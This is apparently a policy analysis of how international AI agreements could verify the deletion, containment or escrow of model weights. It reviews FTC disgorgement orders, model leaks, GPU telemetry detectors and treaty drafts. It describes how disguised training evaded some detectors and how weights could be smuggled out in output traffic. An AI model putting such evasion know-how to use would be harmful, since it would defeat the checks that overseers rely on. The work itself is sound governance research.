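The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone furthest in requiring companies to delete models. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC reasons that a company should not keep what it built with data it obtained unlawfully.

| Company | Date | Conduct | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app | Final order, May 2021 | Used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and misled them about it | Face data used without consent, photos from closed accounts, and any model or algorithm developed wholly or partly with users' biometric data |
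| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo | Settlement, March 2022 | Collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The unlawfully collected data and any model or algorithm developed with it |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Settlement, December 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters | Images from the system and any model or algorithm derived from them |

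WW and Kurbo also paid a $1.5 million penalty, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid had bought its technology from outside suppliers, so the FTC also required it to tell third parties to delete what they had derived from its images. This requirement is a useful precedent because it covers copies held by business partners, but it depends on the company knowing who those partners are and on the partners complying.

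All three settlements relied on sworn statements as evidence of compliance. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to destroy its models and had to confirm in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC can demand further reports, inspect records and interview employees, so it could catch a company that left traces in its records or had an employee willing to talk. A company that violates an order risks heavy fines. Rite Aid also had to let an independent assessor review its information security. None of these measures is a technical search for remaining copies, and such a search could not have proved that none existed.

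An earlier case shows how a certificate of deletion can fail. In 2015 Facebook learned that an app developer had collected data on tens of millions of its users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook demanded that both delete the data and obtained written assurances that they had. It relied on those assurances for more than a year, until newspapers and a former employee of the consultancy reported in March 2018 that copies still existed. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, but the company had already gone bankrupt.

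A sworn statement still has some value because lying in one can be punished. An executive of an ordinary American company has little to gain from keeping an outdated facial recognition model and could go to prison for lying about it. The company may also lose little by deleting the model. Everalbum, which had by then closed its photo app and renamed itself Paravision, told reporters that it had already launched a new model trained without the app users' data. A government that secretly kept a frontier model would face no such threat of punishment, because no foreign court can try its officials for perjury.

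These systems were also much smaller than today's frontier models. The FTC wanted to take away an unfair gain. It did not object to Everalbum using facial recognition, and the company could lawfully build the same capability again from data collected with consent. An agreement to hold back AI would also have to prevent rebuilding.

### Leaks and open release

Once weights have left the developer, withdrawing the model does not stop people who have copies from using it. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users share pieces of a file with each other without a central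 server. Meta sent removal requests to websites that offered the weights or software for downloading them. These requests could make copies harder to find, but could not delete those already downloaded.

Other people quickly built on the model. On 10 March a programmer published llama.cpp, which let people run LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Three days later researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model. They had spent less than 600 dollars fine-tuning it to follow instructions. They soon took their public demonstration offline because it was costly and tended to produce false or harmful text. But they had published the training data and code, which others had already used to make their own versions. By July, Meta had decided to offer the next generation, Llama 2, for general download.

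The LLaMA files had gone to many researchers, which made it harder to identify the person who leaked them. Tracing a leak is easier if each recipient gets a slightly different file. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older Mistral model. Such a watermark may help identify the source and so discourage future leaks, but it doesn't remove the leaked copies from circulation.

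Openly released weights are also hard to recall, even when the developer changes its mind within hours. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the weights of WizardLM-2 and removed them less than a day later because it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Users who had downloaded the files put them online again, and they probably had a right to do so because the licence allowed redistribution.

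Open weights are less of a problem for an agreement than secret ones in one respect, because neither side gains an advantage by hiding a copy of a model that both can download. The two sides could still agree not to use the model for certain purposes, but that agreement would depend entirely on detecting use and would also have to deal with private groups anywhere in the world. But if a leak reaches only one government, that government has a hidden copy that even the developer may not know about.

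### Weights inside a nuclear laboratory

Developers sometimes deliver weights to another organisation. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* names Microsoft as a partner and says scientists at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the system. According to press reports, OpenAI's representatives carried the weights to the laboratory by hand.

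Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that Venado, a machine moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. This is first-hand evidence that the model was installed, but not of how the weights arrived. Hand delivery is plausible, since operators normally keep classified networks separate from the internet.

Carrying a drive by hand gives the sender good control over the journey. People can count the drives, seal them, keep them in sight and destroy them afterwards, much as guards do with nuclear material. But the weights stay on the supercomputer at Los Alamos and OpenAI keeps its own copies, so one more organization now has them. The laboratory can use its copy without sending requests to OpenAI's servers, so the model could continue to run there even if OpenAI retired o3 everywhere else.

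A foreign inspector who wanted to account for every copy of o3 would therefore need cooperation from both the US government and OpenAI. The inspector would also have to examine a classified machine that the US nuclear weapons laboratories share, and its host has strong reasons unrelated to AI to keep foreigners out.

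## Experiments on detecting use instead of possession

A model cannot run until someone loads its weights onto chips, so inspectors who cannot prove that every copy of a withdrawn model is gone can instead monitor the chips that could run it. Chips are expensive and countable, few companies can make them, and a working chip draws power regardless of what its owner has declared. Monitoring chips is the main reply to the argument that agreements fail because nobody can verify deletion.

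Detecting use instead of possession has to work for inference, because someone who restarts a stored model doesn't need to train anything. In 2026 researchers ran several experiments on recognising what a chip is doing, but in most of them they were looking for hidden training.

### Why training is easier to observe than inference

Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of chips for months, while Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. At the same rate, 32 H100s draw about 32 kilowatts. Even a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

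Training also produces a recognisable pattern of power use. In each step, the chips process some data, calculate how every weight should change (the backward pass), exchange results and update the weights. In a large run, the chips go through each step together, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls regularly. The backward pass alone takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, and that a developer cannot remove this difference without giving up training.

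Inference has no backward pass, and the chips running it usually do not work in step, because requests arrive at irregular times and the owner can split the work among small groups of chips, with no data passing between groups. In a commercial data centre, each group would be surrounded by permitted inference that looks much the same.

### The six layers of RAND's framework

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research institute RAND, contains the most detailed plan for watching chips. It splits the task into four checks: that the owner produced the declared models and outputs in the way it says, that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, that known data centres do nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. It proposes three technical layers of evidence and three others, which are whistleblower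 programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. In a full version, each layer could verify compliance on its own, so inspectors would not depend on any single one.

As part of the sensor layer, inspectors re-run a sample of the owner's declared jobs on computers they trust. If the same weights and inputs give different outputs, the declaration was false. Ordinary inference isn't perfectly repeatable, so the owner would have to run the model in a more controlled way for this check to work.

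| Check | What inspectors learn | Could it reveal a withdrawn model? |
|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates from the chip | Which code and weights the chip loaded | Yes, if the owner cannot tamper with the chip's records |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchange | Yes, if the model spans several chips and its traffic doesn't match the declared work |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared outputs came from the declared model | Only if the owner passed off its outputs as another model's |
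| Sensors, such as power meters | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps at what kind of task | It could show undeclared work, but probably not which model did it |
| Staff and intelligence sources | What people know or have recorded | Yes, if someone who knows about it talks |

Certificates would work best with a list of permitted models. If inspectors searched for banned files by their hashes, the owner could change a single weight and get a different hash.

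Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. A secret training programme needs many skilled people, but restarting a stored model may take only one engineer, leaving few possible witnesses.

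The framework is also designed for larger violations that use thousands of chips for several months. A few dozen chips running a withdrawn model are well below that scale.

### Recognising training on a single chip

Rahman and Tajdari tested the cheapest source of data, the counters that Nvidia chips already keep on their power, temperature, memory and activity. They read these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and used the data to build a classifier that recognises training. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work. They then alternated between disguising training and trying to detect it for five rounds, devising 20 families of disguise. When tested on disguises it had not been trained on, the best classifier detected at least 90 per cent of the training in 15 of the 20 families. The hardest disguises, designed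 with full knowledge of an earlier classifier, reduced detection to between 43 and 87 per cent.

These results are of little use if the owner can falsify the counters. Monfared and colleagues note that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say the method needs tamper-resistant counters, an authenticated connection to the inspectors and protected monitoring software.

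An external sensor avoids the problem if the inspectors own it and can guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. A further 680 recordings contained training disguised as inference in four ways. For three of the four disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings even when it had been trained without examples of that disguise.

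It caught only 48 to 88 per cent of the fourth disguise, which mixed small LoRA updates into ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would work against disguises nobody has thought of yet. All four disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. That slowdown might deter a developer in a hurry, but perhaps not someone making a small change to a stored model.

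Training was easier to detect when it was spread over several chips in one machine, because chips that train together exchange data in characteristic patterns. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of such training. None of these experiments tested training across separate data centres, where a developer could keep the work at each site below a reporting threshold. Inspectors would find the run only if each site's share could be detected and someone combined the results. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get harder as new training methods need less communication between sites.

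### Checking a chip against its owner's declaration

A classifier that recognises training cannot catch someone who only runs a withdrawn model. Inspectors would do better to check whether a chip is doing anything its owner has not declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings and a small language model (168 million parameters).

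Kimpson built the detector using only data from permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and idling), and it flagged anything that looked different. Across five kinds of disguise, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test on a separate day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Only about half an hour of that was inference and the chip was idle for the rest, so the data are compatible with up to about six false alarms an hour during inference.

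The method depends on recordings of permitted work, which the inspectors have to make on the owner's chip. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may treat training as normal. When training made up 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of disguised training. To guard against this, the inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later test the detector with realistic violations.

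Kimpson's experiment gives a little evidence that a detector can recognise different kinds of inference. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all of it. But reading prompts and generating text load a chip very differently, because computing speed limits the first and memory speed limits the second, whereas two models of similar design would load it in much the same way. Kimpson used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would notice if someone replaced that model with another.

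### Adding up the computation

If inspectors could show that declared work accounted for everything a chip had computed, they would not have to recognise a hidden model. Every operation uses energy, so a chip's power draw gives some indication of how much it has computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how accurate that indication is on an A100, an older Nvidia chip.

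The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies widely. On the A100 it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mostly because of the number format. An owner can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on hidden work, up to the chip's spare capacity. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. With the measured values, and hidden work in a format that runs twice as fast as the declared one, the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot exclude is

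min(2.14*h* + 0.26, 2(1 − *h*))

in units of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The first term is the limit set by energy and the second the limit set by spare capacity. They meet at *h* = 0.42, where the result is 1.16, so a power meter alone excludes very little. This is a theoretical worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41.

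If inspectors can also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the worst case falls to 0.059 under the strictest assumptions. In a cluster of 1,000 chips, that would still equal 59 chips, more than the 32 on which Hyperstack ran Kimi K3. The model would take up about 2 per cent of the cluster's memory. Accounting of this kind could expose a government that ran a withdrawn model on a large scale, but could not rule out a single copy.

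A single meter on a building's power supply is easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the same researchers simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the regular power fluctuations of training. They detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with 1 per cent false alarms. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows, but over a full day they still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation to reach the same result. They had no measurements from a real data centre. Their method also treats inference as normal background activity, so it would not normally detect a withdrawn model that was only answering requests.

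### Timing probes and chip fingerprints

Besides the memory test described earlier, Monfared and colleagues use three kinds of timed puzzle to measure how busy a chip is. One requires many attempts in parallel, another requires a long sequence of steps, and the third requires large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI. A chip that is busy with something else tends to answer late. Late answers can indicate that a supposedly idle chip is working, but not what it is working on.

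Inspectors also need to know that the chip returning an answer is the one on their list. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) identifies chips by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. In 480 runs on 24 H200s, a single new run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

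A fingerprint can also help to locate a chip, because the reply takes longer to arrive from farther away. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel more than 4,000 kilometres and back. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or heat up, or whether an attacker could imitate them. If the method proves secure, it could help inspectors to check a register of chips, but they would still need another method to find out what the chips were running.

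### From one chip to a hostile state

The experiments show that sensors pick up useful signals, but most of the experiments used one chip or a small group, and the researchers chose the disguises themselves. A government would control the building and thousands of chips, and could spend years looking for a disguise that works. Kimpson did not test an opponent who adapts to the detector. With a reference recorded in a single session, the detector also wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same inference on other days.

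False alarms that hardly matter on one chip become a serious problem in a large data centre. At Kimpson's measured rate of one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could raise the threshold or combine signals from many chips, but either change might let a small hidden job go undetected. These methods are ready for pilot projects in cooperative data centres, but nobody has shown that they would work against a state determined to cheat.

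### How coverage and frequency affect detection

Suppose that a government restarts a withdrawn model on 32 chips and keeps it running. Inspectors monitor a share *s* of all AI chips and check each monitored group every *τ* days. Each check has a probability *p* of recognising the model. If the government picks its chips at random and the checks are independent of each other, the chance of detection after *n* checks is

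*s* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

and the average delay, if the chips are monitored, is *τ* × (1/*p* − 1/2).

All the inputs below are assumptions. Nobody has measured *p* for the inference of a withdrawn model, so its value here is 0.5, close to the lowest result for Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest disguise. The middle value of *s*, 78 per cent, is the share of the world's AI chips whose owners the research group Epoch AI could identify (15.7 million out of 20.2 million, according to Koopmanschap and Barten).

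| Time between checks | Average delay | Detected within a week, 50% of chips monitored | 78% monitored | 99% monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10.5 days | 25% | 39% | 50% |
| 1 day | 1.5 days | 50% | 77% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 50% | 78% | 99% |

Daily checks are about twice as likely as weekly ones to find the model within a week. Hourly checks mainly shorten the delay, because the chance of detection can't exceed the share of chips under monitoring. Even the shortest delay in the table is longer than a restart, which can take under an hour. Inspectors with daily checks need a day and a half on average to find the model, and in that time it could write about 750,000 tokens at the speed Hyperstack measured. If they took a month, the IAEA's detection goal for weapons-grade metal, it could write about 15 million.

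Both simplifying assumptions favour the inspectors. A disguise that defeats one check will often defeat the next. In the simulated data centre, each five-minute window had at least a 27 per cent chance of revealing the training. If the 288 windows in a day had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have revealed it. Yet up to 13 per cent of runs went undetected, partly because the researchers allowed far fewer false alarms in the day-long test.

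A government that wanted to cheat would use unmonitored chips if it had any, rather than choosing chips at random, and these checks would then have no chance of detecting it. If inspectors monitored 99 per cent of the world's AI chips, about 200,000 would remain unmonitored, enough to run thousands of copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

### Small clusters and permitted inference

Inspectors therefore also have to find undeclared chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail here first. They cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. They think inspectors cannot rule out a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s if its owner actively hides it. The owners of 4.5 million chips remain unidentified, and perhaps a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further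 tracing.

The draft treaty mentioned earlier would require monitoring above sixteen H100s. That threshold is about 600 times smaller than the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find, so the treaty would depend on informers or on owners declaring their chips honestly. New chips are easier to control because only a handful of factories can make them, and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site. This would stop the unmonitored stock from growing, but it would not find the chips already in it.

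Even inside a monitored data centre, inspectors would have trouble telling forbidden inference from permitted inference. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that distinguishes kinds of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but it needs such detailed measurements that the work takes 13 to 54 times as long. A withdrawn model may also share its design with a permitted one, for example if one is a fine-tuned version of the other. Both would then perform the same operations on different numbers. Those numbers affect power use, and on the A100 the values that used the most energy used 1.88 times as much as those that used the least. But that comparison included extreme cases such as all zeros, and two trained models probably differ much less. Inspectors would be more likely to tell them apart with certificates or re-running.

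Neither would help if an agreement allowed some uses of a model and banned others, because the weights and the operations would be the same for both. Inspectors would have to examine the prompts and answers, which owners have strong reasons to keep secret.

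## Proposals to keep, contain, hold in escrow or destroy weights

An agreement's rules for existing models matter a great deal because inspectors could easily miss one copy of a withdrawn model running on a few dozen chips. The agreement could let owners keep using existing models, confine the models to monitored buildings, hold them in escrow under shared control, or require their destruction. Only continued use works without proof that no hidden copy remains, and the most detailed draft treaty adopts that option.

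### Letting existing models run

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prevent the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Monitoring would begin above sixteen H100 chips. The agreement would restrict training according to the amount of computation used, but companies and states could keep running the models they already have.

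| Training run | New model | Model older than the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring | Only with approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Older models have a lower limit because many of them are already more powerful than anything the agreement would let a developer train. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They had openly published the weights of many of these, so Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using them but can stop anyone from modifying them heavily. The draft counts any training of an older model as post-training, even if it uses pretraining methods, so a developer cannot avoid the lower limit by calling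 the work pretraining.

The limit still allows substantial changes. At six operations per active parameter for each token, 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train Kimi K3 on about 160 billion more tokens. An owner could use up to 10²² FLOP, enough for 16 billion tokens, without reporting it. LMSYS's overnight run, which improved the model's mathematics, probably took only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, if its training answers were about as long as the test allowed. The draft would make it hard to turn a stored model into a much stronger one, but an owner could make small changes, probably including removing safeguards, without telling anyone.

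Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer has to report its plans to the coalition's technical agency, including the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then have to approve the run in writing. The agency may ask for checkpoints and the finished model, so it can obtain an older model's weights if the owner trains that model further on this scale. The articles on training and chips don't require owners to declare or hand over a model that they only store or run. *Article IV* in the version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues for such a treaty, gives the agency the same right to checkpoints but treats a run as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time. Each checkpoint the agency receives is another copy that someone could steal.

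The draft's rules for chips are much stricter than its rules for weights. States have to move every cluster above the threshold into declared facilities within 120 days, update their register of these clusters at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as working until the agency has certified its destruction. The draft has no similar certificate for the destruction of weights, which no agency could honestly certify.

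*Article II* of If Anyone Builds It notes that the threshold of sixteen H100s is twice the limit that the book described as clearly safe. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold makes secret training slow. At a useful speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, sixteen H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, six months for 10²³ and five years for 10²⁴.

It does less to prevent secret inference, because it counts operations per second and ignores memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules for China, has about 15 per cent of an H100's computing speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. A cluster of 107 H20s would be just under the threshold and have about 10 terabytes of memory, enough for several copies of Kimi K3. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to prevent training across many small sites. Such a cap would also close this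 gap.

All this assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues warn that if someone has trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and the controls would be more invasive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) makes the same point and lists dozens of measures that governments might need, including securing weights against theft, limiting open release and building models that run only on particular hardware. It does not list deleting weights. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states that trusted no method of monitoring could switch off their chips and let rival inspectors check. This would also stop them from using harmless models.

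### Destroying models to lengthen breakout time

An essay posted online in September 2026, before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, argues that some existing models are too close to being dangerous. It takes its method from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Negotiators would first define the dangerous capabilities, such as AI that can improve itself without human help or that enables people to carry out biological attacks. They would then set the permitted level of capability low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need an estimated two to three years to reach the dangerous capabilities. The author chose this target because such estimates are very uncertain and the actual time should be at least one year, so that governments have time to react.

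The essay argues that AI needs a larger margin than uranium because a stronger model helps researchers build the next one, whereas owning half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make the other half easier to enrich. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because a state with partly enriched uranium has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

In the author's view, AI in September 2026 was only one to two years from full self-improvement, so a freeze at that level would leave too little time. The author's gut instinct is therefore to destroy at least the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Negotiators could also lengthen breakout time by limiting chips. In the essay's hypothetical example, a pause that permits GPT-6 and *N* chips per organisation might have about the same breakout time as one that permits only the older Fable 5.0 and 2*N*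 chips per organisation.

Destroying closed models cannot push the starting point back further than the best open-weight model, which the essay puts six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If the closed models were one to two years from the dangerous level, the open ones would be 18 to 32 months away at the same pace. The lower end of this range is short of the two-year target, so the agreement would need strict limits on chips even if the closed models were destroyed.

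The other side also has to believe that the weights are gone. Suppose both sides agree to destroy GPT-6 and therefore allow each other 2*N* chips instead of *N*. A state that secretly kept a copy would then have the stronger model and twice as many chips as the planners thought safe with that model. Cautious planners who cannot verify deletion would have to assume that a copy exists and set the limit at *N*, which they could have done without destroying anything.

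A hidden copy would do less damage here than under an agreement that bans a finished capability. The author doesn't think that GPT-6 can fully automate AI research, so a cheater would still need months or years of work on many chips, which inspectors could look for. If one side faked a deletion, the other would lose some of its warning time, but probably not all of it.

The essay also proposes making the permitted level adjustable. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, for example, the authority might order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back on its predecessor. Any state that expected such an order would have a reason to hide a copy of each model beforehand. A list of named models would also need frequent updating. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of the essay's publication.

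### A ban on possession without a way to check it

The AI policy researcher Andrea Miotti drafted a much broader ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). States would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Few models were that large when Miotti wrote. A state that joined such a treaty now would be in breach immediately unless it had already got rid of every model above the limit, including those its citizens had downloaded.

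Yet the treaty's main articles don't require anyone to declare existing weights, and they set no procedure for destroying them or for checking that a state has done so. States must report large concentrations of hardware and let others verify these reports. They must also prepare emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for instance by withdrawing online access to it, but withdrawing access would leave the weights with their owner.

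Scher and colleagues' agreement permits people to run existing models, so its articles on training and chips can leave out stored weights. Miotti's treaty also leaves them out, which is a serious gap because a state could break the treaty's central rule by keeping a file of weights that nobody is looking for.

### Confining weights to a few data centres

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider how states could permit a model and still control what people do with it. Inspectors would need to know about every running copy and ensure that each one operates under the agreed oversight. They think the most promising way to account for every copy is to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained the model, or in a small number of others. In late 2024 they thought this would take one to five years to develop. MIRI's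 *Summary*, published in 2026, still calls monitoring every copy difficult, but possibly manageable if a few data centres can keep the weights secure.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes what such a site might look like. SL5 stands for security level 5, which aims to protect weights against the most capable state attackers. The developer keeps its most sensitive models in weight enclaves, isolated networks that run only authorised software. Each enclave must be in a single facility, with no network connection to other enclaves. The standard limits how much data can leave over the network, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives under guard. It acknowledges that these rules raise difficult questions for developers who want to train one model across several sites.

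A limit on outgoing data is hard to combine with a popular service. If 100,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, their answers would total a terabyte in 14 hours. Someone who could hide stolen data in just 1 per cent of that traffic could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about two months. A confined model would therefore have to serve fewer users, or inspectors would have to examine its answers for hidden data.

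The standard is also meant for developers protecting their weights from thieves. Under a treaty, the developer and its government might themselves try to take a copy, so Scher and Thiergart say the security must also withstand insiders. They suggest that states work on this security together. They also recommend building AI data centres away from other computers and from sensitive military sites, to make inspections less intrusive. This would rule out arrangements such as the copy of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos.

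Besides encrypting the weights for particular chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest a more speculative way to keep track of copies. Data centres anywhere could run most of a model but send their intermediate results to a monitored site, which would compute one missing layer. Inspectors at that site would know about all use of the model, as long as nobody else could reproduce the layer.

Containment, like deletion, works best for a model that its developer has confined since the start of training, because it provides no way to find copies people have already made.

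### Developing models in a joint facility

States that don't trust each other's data centres could jointly train and store the strongest models. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose.

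Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that members of a single project could spend more time on safety because no competitor would be about to overtake them, and that they could keep restricting the project as needed. But Finke warns that the project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become powerful compared with any single member. If an agreement required a certain state to join before the pause could end, that state could prolong the pause by refusing.

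A joint facility would offer better evidence about copies than any later inspection, because people from rival states could watch the weights from the first training step. They would still have to watch each other, because an insider could steal the weights. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch firm that supplied Urenco, a company founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium together. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them to help build its own enrichment plant, and the designs later spread to other countries. The partners could account for all their uranium and still lose the information that mattered. Model weights are information too, and a thief who had them wouldn't need to build anything comparable to an enrichment plant.

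### How escrow would work

With escrow, an owner gives up control of a model for a time but can get it back under agreed conditions. The owner encrypts the weights, and several parties share control of the key.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes forms of shared control in which a model can run only if all parties agree. Each party might hold some of the parameters, a share of every parameter, or one of several keys that are all needed to read the results. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) concluded that computing on encrypted numbers, or on numbers split into shares, was too slow and demanding for training large networks. Dividing the parameters among the parties takes much less computation, but someone with most of the model may be able to train a replacement for the rest.

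*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a system in which many participants run a model together, each holding only part of it. The weights keep changing in a way that leaves the model's results the same, so parts collected at different times don't fit together. The design is meant to let participants charge for access to the model, but a similar method might help governments run a model together without any of them being able to take it.

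If every party has to agree, each has a veto, and the loss of a single key can make the model permanently unusable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method that divides a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can restore it. Escrow for weights could use this method.

1. Inspectors run the model and confirm that it is the one the owner promised to deposit.
2. A device that all sides trust encrypts the weights with a random key, divides the key into *n* shares and erases the original key.
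3. Each holder takes one share, and the encrypted file goes into storage at several sites.
4. The owner deletes all its other copies.
5. When at least *k* holders agree to release the model, they enter their shares into approved hardware, which restores the key and runs the model without revealing the weights.

The inspectors' test matters because an owner could otherwise deposit a weaker model or a meaningless file. The approved hardware matters just as much because, if the holders restored the key on an ordinary computer, whoever controlled that computer could copy the weights, and the escrow would no longer control access to them after the first use.

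Barnett and colleagues give their lowest rating for technical readiness to models that run only on specific hardware. They use that rating for ideas that lack even a working prototype. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take two to six years to restrict most of the world's AI chips to approved models.

### A three-of-five example

Suppose that the United States, China, France, India and an international agency each hold a share, and any three can release the model. Take 42 as a very small key. The device chooses two random numbers, say 10 and 3, and calculates

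42 + 10*x* + 3*x*²

for *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The five shares are 55, 74, 99, 130 and 167. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out its value at *x* = 0, which is the key. For the first three holders, the calculation is

3 × 55 − 3 × 74 + 99 = 42

Two holders cannot recover the key, because many different curves pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares give no information about the key.

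There are ten possible groups of three. Four of them exclude the United States, four exclude China, and one excludes both. So neither government could block a release alone, and both would probably object to this. The rules could require the consent of both governments plus one other holder, but each government would then have a veto, as on the council that governs Scher and colleagues' agreement.

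The number of shares required also determines which accidents are most likely. The table assumes that each share independently has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and a 5 per cent chance of being lost.

| Shares required | Thief can restore the key | Nobody can restore the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

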